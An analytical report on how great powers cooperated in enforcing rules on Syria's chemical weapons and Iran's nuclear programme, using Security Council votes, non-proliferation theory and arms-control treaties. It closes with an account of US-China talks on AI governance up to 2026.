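In Syria, the great powers worked together on removing chemical weapons for about nine months, from September 2013 to June 2014, and on identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks for a little over two years, from August 2015 to November 2017. On Iran, the six powers stayed united for just over twelve years, from the London meeting of January 2006 to the American withdrawal. Their unity on Iran lasted longer partly because they were willing to drop their original demand that Iran stop enriching uranium.

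The most durable result was the physical destruction of all the chemicals that Syria declared and shipped out, and of its 27 declared production facilities, which no later veto could undo. Resolution 2118 also remains in force. The OPCW still treats it as part of the legal basis for its work in Syria, and it binds the new government as it bound Assad's.

The limits on Iran's nuclear programme have lasted less well, because Iran could reverse most of them. It gave up most of its enriched uranium in 2015 but kept its centrifuges and expertise. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

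## What do Security Council votes and vetoes reveal about great-power unity?

Security Council votes show fairly reliably whether the permanent members would accept a particular text. Yearly totals are a much weaker guide to their unity, because they combine a few bitterly disputed questions with many on which the members agree. The obvious things to count are vetoes, unanimous resolutions, abstentions by permanent members, and Chapter VII resolutions.

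### The record since 2006

The table begins in 2006, the year the six powers first negotiated with Iran together. The veto figures come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025), which counts vetoes of amendments as well as whole drafts. The yearly resolution totals come from the Council's consecutive numbering.

| Year | Resolutions adopted | Proposals vetoed | US vetoes | Russian vetoes, alone or with China |
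|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 87 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2007 | 56 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2008 | 65 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2009 | 48 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2010 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 66 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2012 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2013 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 63 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2015 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | 77 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 61 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2018 | 54 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2019 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 57 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
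| 2021 | 57 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 54 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Over these twenty years the Council adopted 1,160 resolutions. Vetoes stopped 52 proposals, 39 of them in the second decade. The United States and Russia never vetoed the same proposal, and China never vetoed one without Russia.

The Council had adopted 18 resolutions in 2026 by 29 September, going by the numbering in Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*, compared with 26 by 30 September 2025. Russia and China had vetoed at least two drafts in 2026, one on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and one on the Iran sanctions experts. The veto on the experts was still the Council's most recent on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

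Counting rules affect these figures. The veto list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* leaves out the amendments vetoed in 2023 and 2025, so it shows two vetoes for 2025 instead of four. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's vote against a proposal counts as a veto only if the proposal would otherwise have passed. In September 2025 the United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted. Only four members supported it, so those votes were not vetoes, and the table omits one of the year's most important splits.

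Most of the draft resolutions vetoed since 2000 concerned two conflicts. In *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, Sievers and Daws (2025) counted 58, of which 19 concerned Israel and the Palestinians and 18 concerned Syria. American vetoes are a particularly poor guide to relations with Russia, because 13 of the 14 in the table concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and neither Britain nor France joined any of them.

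A low number of vetoes doesn't prove that the powers agree, either. In the 1990s they vetoed only ten drafts, the fewest of any decade. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) notes that relations among the permanent members were comparatively good, but also that the United States was dominant and some states were too weak to challenge it.

### How often the Council is unanimous

Unanimity on the Council declined later than one might expect from the number of vetoes. In 2012, Russia and China vetoed two drafts on Syria, but the Council adopted 49 of its 53 resolutions unanimously, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*. The review concluded that the Council was divided on only a limited number of issues.

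The Council adopted 494 of 589 resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The unanimous share averaged about 87 per cent from 2014 to 2021. It fell to 67 per cent in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and was 70 per cent in 2023, as IANS (2024) reported from UN figures. It then fell to 65 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2025.

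Sievers and Daws (2025) think that divisive votes have increased since 2000 partly because some members are less willing to keep their disputes out of public view. But the Council also agrees less often on presidential and press statements, which it issues without a vote and which need the consent of all fifteen members. Presidential statements fell from an average of 22 a year in 2011–2020 to eight in 2025, and press statements fell from an average of 88 a year in 2013–2022 to 34 in 2025. These declines are hard to explain by greater openness alone.

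The unanimity figures don't show who disagreed with whom. In February 2025 the United States, Russia and China all voted for Resolution 2774, which called for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. Britain, France and three other European members abstained because the text did not mention Ukraine's territorial integrity. In the yearly total, this split between the United States and its allies counts the same as one between the United States and Russia.

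Counting abstentions by the permanent members avoids that problem if the count lists which countries abstained. It separates the texts a great power supports from those it merely lets through. For example, Russia and China abstained on the American plan for Gaza in November 2025 and on extending an international force in Haiti in September 2026, and the United States got both resolutions without their endorsement.

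The number of Chapter VII resolutions is the least useful of the four measures for comparing one year with the next. Many of these resolutions renew existing sanctions or peacekeeping missions, so the total depends on how many mandates are running and how long each lasts. In September 2026 the Council extended its sanctions on Sudan for only four weeks, so it would soon have to vote again. Members who cannot agree on a long mandate can therefore pass more resolutions. The measure is more useful over long periods, since the Council created only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War.

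It also misclassifies the cases that matter here. Resolution 2118 bound Syria to disarm but did not invoke Chapter VII, so it would not count. Resolution 1696, the first on Iran's enrichment programme, invoked Chapter VII and so would count, although it imposed no penalty.

### Syria: a unanimous vote between vetoes

These were the main votes on the Syrian war up to the end of 2015:

| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
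|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2011 | Condemn the government's crackdown | 9–2–4 | Vetoed |
| 4 February 2012 | Demand an end to the violence | 13–2–0 | Vetoed |
| 14 April 2012 | Send the first ceasefire observers | 15–0–0 | Resolution 2042 |
| 21 April 2012 | Set up a full observer mission | 15–0–0 | Resolution 2043 |
| 19 July 2012 | Threaten the government with sanctions | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |
| 20 July 2012 | Keep the observers for a final 30 days | 15–0–0 | Resolution 2059 |
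| 27 September 2013 | Eliminate Syria's chemical weapons | 15–0–0 | Resolution 2118 |
| 22 February 2014 | Demand access for humanitarian aid | 15–0–0 | Resolution 2139 |
| 22 May 2014 | Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | Vetoed |
| 14 July 2014 | Let aid cross the border without the government's consent | 15–0–0 | Resolution 2165 |
| 6 March 2015 | Condemn the use of chlorine as a weapon | 14–0–1 | Resolution 2209 |
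| 7 August 2015 | Investigate who carried out chemical attacks | 15–0–0 | Resolution 2235 |
| 18 December 2015 | Endorse a plan for peace talks | 15–0–0 | Resolution 2254 |

Whether the great powers agreed on Syria depended more on the proposal than on the year. Russia and China cast all the vetoes together. They blocked proposals to condemn, threaten or prosecute the Syrian government, but voted for observers, aid and disarmament. In July 2012, a veto and a unanimous vote for a short extension of the observer mission came a day apart. William Hague evidently left out that extension when he called Resolution 2118 the first on Syria in 17 months.

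The yearly figures for 2013 are therefore a poor guide to cooperation on Syria. There were no vetoes that year, but members were so divided over the war that they did not vote on any resolution about it between July 2012 and September 2013. The Council also adopted only 47 resolutions, fewer than in any other year from 2006 to 2023. Security Council Report noted this decline in its review of the year, but called the inspection regime under one of those resolutions, Resolution 2118, groundbreaking.

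The figures for 2015 are misleading in a similar way. Russia vetoed a resolution commemorating the Srebrenica genocide on 8 July and one on the downing of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine on 29 July. Between those vetoes, on 20 July, it voted to endorse the nuclear agreement with Iran.

### Iran: united powers without a unanimous Council

UN voting records show these tallies for the seven substantive resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme up to 2015, excluding the yearly renewals of the sanctions experts' mandate.

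| Resolution | Date | For–against–abstaining | Members that did not vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Qatar (against) |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15–0–0 | None |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15–0–0 | None |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Indonesia (abstained) |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | 15–0–0 | None |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Brazil and Turkey (against), Lebanon (abstained) |
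| 2231 | 20 July 2015 | 15–0–0 | None |

All five permanent members voted for each of the seven resolutions, but only four of the seven (57 per cent) were adopted unanimously. That is below the Council's overall rate of 61 per cent for 2025, when the permanent members were openly split over Iran. Seven resolutions are too few for a precise percentage, but the comparison shows that unanimity in the full Council can be a poor measure of agreement among the permanent members.

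A Security Council vote can fall short of unanimity even when the great powers agree, because the ten elected members also vote but had little part in the great powers' bargain. Even if each elected member were 95 per cent likely to support a text and decided independently, the chance of all ten supporting it would be only about 60 per cent. On Iran, the elected members cast 65 of their 70 votes in favour. Brazil and Turkey opposed Resolution 1929 because they had just negotiated their own fuel exchange with Tehran, so their votes reflected a dispute with the great powers rather than among them.

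Unanimity was also a poor guide to how much a resolution demanded. Resolution 1835, adopted unanimously seven weeks after Russia went to war with Georgia, repeated the Council's earlier demands on Iran without adding sanctions. Resolution 1929 imposed the heaviest UN sanctions of the series and received the fewest votes.

### Why Russia and China voted yes

Russia and China could have let all these resolutions pass by abstaining. Erik Voeten's work on outside options gives a reason to expect this. He found that in the 1990s they often abstained on measures they disliked when the United States could act without them. In July 1994, for example, China abstained when the Council authorised an American-led force to remove Haiti's military rulers. In October 1998 both countries abstained on Resolution 1203, on Kosovo, while NATO was threatening Yugoslavia with air strikes.

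By abstaining, they avoided endorsing a policy that a veto might not have stopped. In September 2013 Russia again faced the prospect of the United States attacking another country without a Council mandate, but this time Russia voted yes.

The best explanation is that Resolution 2118 offered an alternative to the attack instead of approving it. Russia had also helped to write the plan and wanted credit for it, so abstaining would have been odd. The resolutions on Iran didn't authorise force either. In March 2011, between the last round of Iran sanctions and the vote on Syria, Russia and China abstained when the Council authorised military action in Libya. This suggests that the content of a resolution mattered more to them than the general state of relations with Washington, though there are too few votes to be sure.

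On Iran, Russia and China had further reasons to vote yes rather than abstain. Western governments had weakened each text partly in return for their support. Abstaining would have encouraged Iran to think it could divide the group, and would have made it harder for Russia to argue, as it did in 2010, that states should not go beyond the sanctions the Council had approved.

Russia and China gave the resolutions more support than was legally needed, so their yes votes are evidence of more than acquiescence. But the votes alone cannot show whether the two countries shared the Western powers' aims, had obtained a text they could accept, or expected something in return. All three reasons may have contributed to Russia's decision to vote yes in 2010.

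### Disagreement without a veto

The most effective veto threats may not appear in the voting record. Security Council Report notes that members usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they reasonably expect the Council to adopt it. If a permanent member objects earlier, there may be no text to examine, and an implied threat is even harder to document than an open one. In 2025, for instance, resistance from China and Russia helped to prevent a resolution or presidential statement on Myanmar's civil war for months without adding to the year's count of vetoes. Members agreed on only one press statement.

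Security Council Report proposes that an independent institute fill the gap by systematically recording veto threats. The institute would ask what each draft resolution contained, who threatened to veto it and how they conveyed the threat. The record would still be uncertain, because a government might deny having made a threat.

A list of votes also doesn't show the concessions behind them, such as the cuts Russia and China obtained in the draft resolutions on Iran or the sanctions relief Russian companies received in 2010.

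After a resolution passes, Council members can still obstruct it through the committees that oversee sanctions. Security Council Report's *In Hindsights* explains that the chairs of these committees convene meetings, brief the Council and handle requests to add names to sanctions lists or remove them. All fifteen Council members must agree on the chairs, so one government can hold up the appointments without casting a veto.

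In 2025 the members did not agree on the chairs until 29 May, then the longest delay on record. Until then, the Council's monthly presidents took on urgent tasks, but any member could object. The 2026 delay was longer. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the Council still had not agreed on that year's chairs. The cause was the dispute over whether the UN sanctions on Iran were back in force.

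The dispute over Iran sanctions thus disrupted the leadership of committees that dealt with other countries. In June the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) said that Council measures must have the support of "functioning subsidiary bodies" and not merely exist on paper. By then the deadlock had lasted five months, yet the Iran dispute appeared in that year's veto count only as the April veto on shipping.

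Members can also vote for a policy and then fail to pay for it. In November 2025 the United States owed $2.37 billion to the UN peacekeeping budget, China owed $697 million and Russia owed $193 million. These debts contributed to a 15 per cent cut in spending on missions the Council had authorised, although late payment is not always deliberate obstruction.

### The most informative combination

The best way to judge great-power unity is to follow one issue at a time from the first draft resolution to enforcement. The first evidence is how each permanent member voted, with abstentions counted separately from yes votes. Comparing the adopted text with earlier drafts then shows how much the sponsors gave up for those votes. The last evidence is whether the same governments applied the measure, funded it and let its committees and inspectors work.

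The evidence on Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014 points to real but limited cooperation. All five permanent members voted for the resolution, Russia kept automatic penalties out of it, and Russia and China sent ships to help carry it out. On Iran in 2026, the permanent members split in the vote on the sanctions experts and disagreed about whether the sanctions existed.

The same method ranks the June 2010 Iran resolution above the September 2008 one, even though a larger share of the Council voted for the 2008 resolution. That resolution only repeated what the permanent members had already agreed. In 2010 they agreed on heavier sanctions, and Russia then cancelled its missile sale to Iran.

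## Do great powers enforce rules on themselves as they do on weaker states?

Great powers do not enforce rules on themselves as they do on weaker states. They sometimes agree to limit their own weapons, but when one breaks the agreement, the others can do little except protest, impose their own penalties or stop complying too.

Four questions distinguish such mutual restraint from enforcement against third states, as in Syria and Iran. The table uses them to compare Syria's disarmament with New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

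| Question | Syria's chemical weapons | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the limits? | Syria | The United States and Russia |
| Who can punish a violation? | The great powers, together or alone | The other party, mainly by ending its own restraint |
| What does a violation cost the other powers? | A weaker norm and a more dangerous region | Possibly a shift in nuclear strength against them |
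| Can the violator veto Security Council action? | No, though Russia could do it for Syria | Yes |

The answer to the third question explains much of the difference. Assad's chlorine attacks did not weaken the American military, so Washington could choose whether to respond. A rival that secretly builds missiles is more dangerous. Each great power therefore wants to detect the other's cheating early and be free to respond at once, without waiting for a vote in which the violator takes part.

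### How the superpowers policed the spread of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids every other member from having them. The United States, often working with the Soviet Union, tried to stop these weapons from spreading, and Dalton (2026) considers the American efforts remarkably effective, with a few exceptions such as Israel, India and Pakistan.

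Scholars have usually explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as either a grand bargain or a cartel. In the grand bargain, most states gave up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament by the nuclear powers. In the cartel, the superpowers imposed the treaty on everyone else. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined the two views in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their theory, most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, but the superpowers had to coerce the few states that wanted the bomb regardless.

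Coercion is worthwhile for the superpowers only if few states need it. Suppose that coercing one state takes 10 units of effort, shared equally between two superpowers, and that stopping proliferation is worth 100 units to each. If ten states resist, each superpower must contribute 50 units, so enforcement is worthwhile. If fifty resist, each must contribute 250 and would do better to let the weapons spread. Willing compliance also depends on coercion, because a state that has renounced the bomb may reconsider if its neighbour gets away with building one.

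The superpowers also needed each other to enforce the treaty. If only one had enforced it, that state would have carried the whole burden, and its rival could have exploited the quarrel by befriending the target. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its own clients acquire nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers changed their minds because France and China became less obedient allies once they had the bomb. Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against other states' interests.

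To test the theory, they compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found that the reactions matched their predictions. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who disputes part of the theory, accepts that they offer abundant evidence that the superpowers colluded. The superpowers pressed other states to join the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and did not offer help or reassurance to would-be nuclear powers.

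Archival research supports this. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to control their sales. Vaynman, writing in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), notes that the Soviet Union backed the group early, while Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, found his West European allies the most troublesome. Bell et al. (2023) list three friends of the United States, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, among the states that Washington coerced or persuaded to abandon nuclear programmes.

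Coe and Vaynman infer that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. Their data on reactions to violations cannot show whether this is right, because the treaty's effect depends on how many states would have built weapons if nobody had threatened them. The data do not include states that gave up before committing a violation.

### What the reviewers objected to

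Nuti's main objection, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), is that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, rather than troublesome allies, brought the superpowers together. He thinks it made both want to stabilise Europe and, above all, keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian, asked how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1950s and the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Both objections concern why collusion began and do little to challenge the account of how enforcement worked.

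Nuti's example of India is a stronger objection. In 1967 and 1968 Moscow resented India's criticism of the proposed Non-Proliferation Treaty because it might have encouraged West Germany to stay out. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed, and Moscow did not criticise the test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. The United States behaved similarly towards Pakistan when it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

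Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, found that among states that sought nuclear weapons, those that had joined more of the non-proliferation agreements were less likely to suffer sanctions or attacks on their nuclear sites. Kaplow's explanation is that other governments expect such states to be easier to persuade and less dangerous if persuasion fails. The decision whether to punish nearly always rests with individual governments, so enforcement is far from automatic even against third states.

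It is also unclear whether the theory applies beyond two superpowers. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the Cold War gave hold-outs chances to escape superpower pressure, and that non-proliferation grew stronger once the United States had no equal. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe expects nuclear suppliers to find it harder to cooperate if several great powers compete. Russia's record since the Cold War is mixed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it largely supported efforts to uncover and reverse Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1990s, but after the 2003 invasion it came to see American enforcement as an illegal violation of sovereignty. It also complained that Washington punished adversaries and made exceptions for allies.

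Julia Macdonald asked in her review whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. China's votes for sanctions on Iran up to 2010 suggested that it might if it got something in return, but its veto in September 2026 suggests that it would not.

### Why rivals rarely accept inspectors

Two rivals that agree to limit their own weapons each need to know whether the other is cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to such agreements is that inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected state.

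They model a state, B, that could arm in secret, and another, A, that could respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or going to war. Each attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let G be B's gain from arming successfully, compared with its position after punishment. Let S be the value that a deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war. A can offer B up to this amount as a reward and withdraw it if B cheats. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can stop B from cheating if

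(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. For example, if λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, B's expected gain is 8 and its expected loss is 2 + 18τ. To deter B, A must therefore be able to detect at least one failed attempt in three. If spies and satellites can do that, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to accept inspections.

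Inspection raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a war. Beyond some point, A would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so B will not allow that much inspection. A deal is possible only if the inspection A needs stays below that point. In this model only B can arm, but Coe and Vaynman reach similar results in an online appendix for the case where both sides can.

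Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so foreign spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly between civilian and military work, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty called its small stock of weapons.

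When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time, then decided that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round it proposed continuous monitoring of a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the whole class of missiles.

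The new inspection plan may not have been the only cause of that success. Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in 1985, and the Soviet leadership came to believe that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can itself make arms control possible.

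Weaker states face the trade-off too. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened. That goes too far, because the United States also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. Their argument better explains the 2015 agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but much less monitoring of military bases, where inspectors might have found targets for a future attack.

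Great powers can press a weaker state to accept the risk of opening itself to inspectors, but nobody can press the United States, Russia or China in the same way. Syria let inspectors in under threat of attack, and Russian protection made doing so less dangerous for Assad.

### No penalty for a permanent member

The United States and Russia were still destroying their own chemical weapons when they gave Syria nine months to eliminate its stockpile. Both had missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012. The other members let them finish late, requiring extra reporting but imposing no penalty. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Their stockpiles were more than twenty times the size of Syria's, and both governments eventually destroyed everything they had declared, so the delays were not simple evasion. But Syria had to accept a timetable that others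 wrote, and Kerry raised the possibility of force when it fell behind, although no government had threatened the United States or Russia over their own delays.

The Security Council cannot punish a permanent member against its will. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion and demanding that Russia withdraw. Russia vetoed it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The Council then used a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but it has no power to order sanctions. Western governments imposed their own, but most other states did not join them.

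The same immunity protects the United States. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua by supporting rebels and mining harbours. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. Other states cannot threaten a permanent member with expulsion from the UN either, because the General Assembly can expel a member only on the Council's recommendation, which the permanent member can veto.

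No member has a veto at the OPCW, yet its members have also treated Russia more leniently than Syria. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia, which Britain accused of a nerve-agent attack in England in 2018, lost its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election but kept its vote in the full membership. The veto is therefore only part of the explanation, and governments also hesitate to penalise a state that can retaliate.

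### Did the Concert of Europe restrain its own members?

The distinction between enforcement and restraint is hardest to maintain for the Concert of Europe, the arrangement among the great powers after 1815. Its rules applied to large and small states alike, and its five main members (Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and France) did not fight one another until 1854.

Some episodes suggest that the members did restrain each other. In 1831 the French king declined the throne of newly independent Belgium on his son's behalf after Britain objected. In 1840 France supported Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, who had taken Syria from the Ottoman Empire. The other four powers agreed to make him withdraw. The French government talked of war, but the king backed down, and in 1841 France joined the others in a convention on the Turkish straits.

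In the second episode, however, the four powers isolated France but did not attack it. British and Austrian ships bombarded the forces of its client, Muhammad Ali, so even this success was partly a case of enforcement against a third state.

The great powers did little to enforce the rules on one another. In 1846 Austria annexed Kraków, which the peace settlement of 1815 had made a free city. Russia and Prussia consented, while Britain and France only protested. In 1853 Russia occupied two Ottoman principalities on the Danube. Diplomats in Vienna failed to settle the dispute, and Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854. They did punish a great power, but the war ended the Concert of Europe, at least as Jervis dates it.

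The long peace may also have had other causes, such as exhaustion after the Napoleonic Wars and fear of revolution at home. It is hard to tell whether a government held back because of the Concert's rules or because it expected the other powers to stop it.

Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, argues that rules binding great powers are vulnerable whenever the balance of power changes, because a state that has grown stronger will demand new rules or ignore the old ones. Choi attributes the collapse of the Concert of Europe to the rise of industrial Britain and the lack of a common interest between Russia and the Western powers. In Choi's view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the end of the Cold War because its rules mainly constrain minor powers.

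The Concert of Europe and the joint enforcement against Syria and Iran both involved several great powers, but only the Concert bound the great powers themselves. Choi calls an institution effective if its members cooperate in good faith on a problem, even if they don't solve it, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty can count as effective even though North Korea built nuclear weapons. The Concert also lasted almost four decades, much longer than joint enforcement against Syria or Iran, so great powers can evidently restrain themselves for a long time. But it had no penalty short of war for a member that refused to back down, and the method that worked in 1840 required four powers to isolate one.

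### Why rivals keep treaties without joint punishment

Rival powers have often agreed to limit their own arms by treaty, from the naval agreements of the 1920s to New START. These treaties work because each side keeps to the limits as long as the other does and both prefer the limits to an arms race. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if one side is caught cheating, the deal ends and the other side arms or attacks, without needing a third party's agreement.

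Modern treaties usually also let a government leave legally, after giving notice, if it decides that its supreme interests are at risk. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and did not accuse Russia of a violation. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. No one else could keep either treaty in force.

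New START ended more gradually. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years without conditions, although some American experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty did not cover, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The Security Council played no part in enforcing the treaty, and either side could have vetoed an attempt to do so.

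Reciprocity is also weaker in practice than in the model, because a government may be slow to use its only penalty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids confronting violations to protect negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty is some evidence for this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave for another five years. But delay can be reasonable, because leaving a treaty frees the violator from every remaining limit and ends any inspections that still work.

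New START was in force for fifteen years, about three years longer than the six powers stayed united on Iran. It lasted through Russia's annexation of Crimea and almost four years of full-scale war in Ukraine, though there were no inspections during the war.

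## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They had also agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had accepted a limit on the AI models its country builds or releases, and the two had arranged no inspections or penalties.

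### The first talks and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi called for them. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese delegation came from six bodies, including the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the internet regulator.

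Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. China's science and industry ministries took part, so the problem was probably the people chosen rather than the agencies.

The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a "trap".

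In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons (Malay Mail (2026)). The agreement covers only that decision, though some accounts describe it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. An early-warning system could still use AI to identify incoming missiles and leave the decision to a president. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop", so the agreement required nothing new of it.

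Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results of the Geneva talks as modest. Sullivan thought the nuclear statement mattered because it showed the two governments could agree on something about AI, and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks.

### How the talks resumed

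According to the newsletter aisafetychina, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after the Geneva meeting. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025, but the Chinese commitments listed first in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) concerned fentanyl, rare earths and semiconductor companies.

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The White House had not yet formally announced it, though Trump and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had confirmed it informally (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

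New AI capabilities had given both governments more reason to talk. The Carnegie Endowment noted before the visit that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two American models, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks. Chinese models would probably soon be as capable, and criminals could misuse any country's models anywhere.

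The first session took place in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. He described a formal channel that would include an emergency hotline, and named runaway AI agents as one of the main risks on which the two sides sought a common understanding (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)). The Chinese delegation had dismissed that subject in Geneva.

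Holding the AI session within the trade talks gave it a regular schedule and the attention of senior officials. This arrangement may also make compartmentalisation harder, because when the same officials negotiate tariffs and AI safety, either government can more easily delay one to gain something on the other.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list of results the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both documents' passages on AI.

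| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
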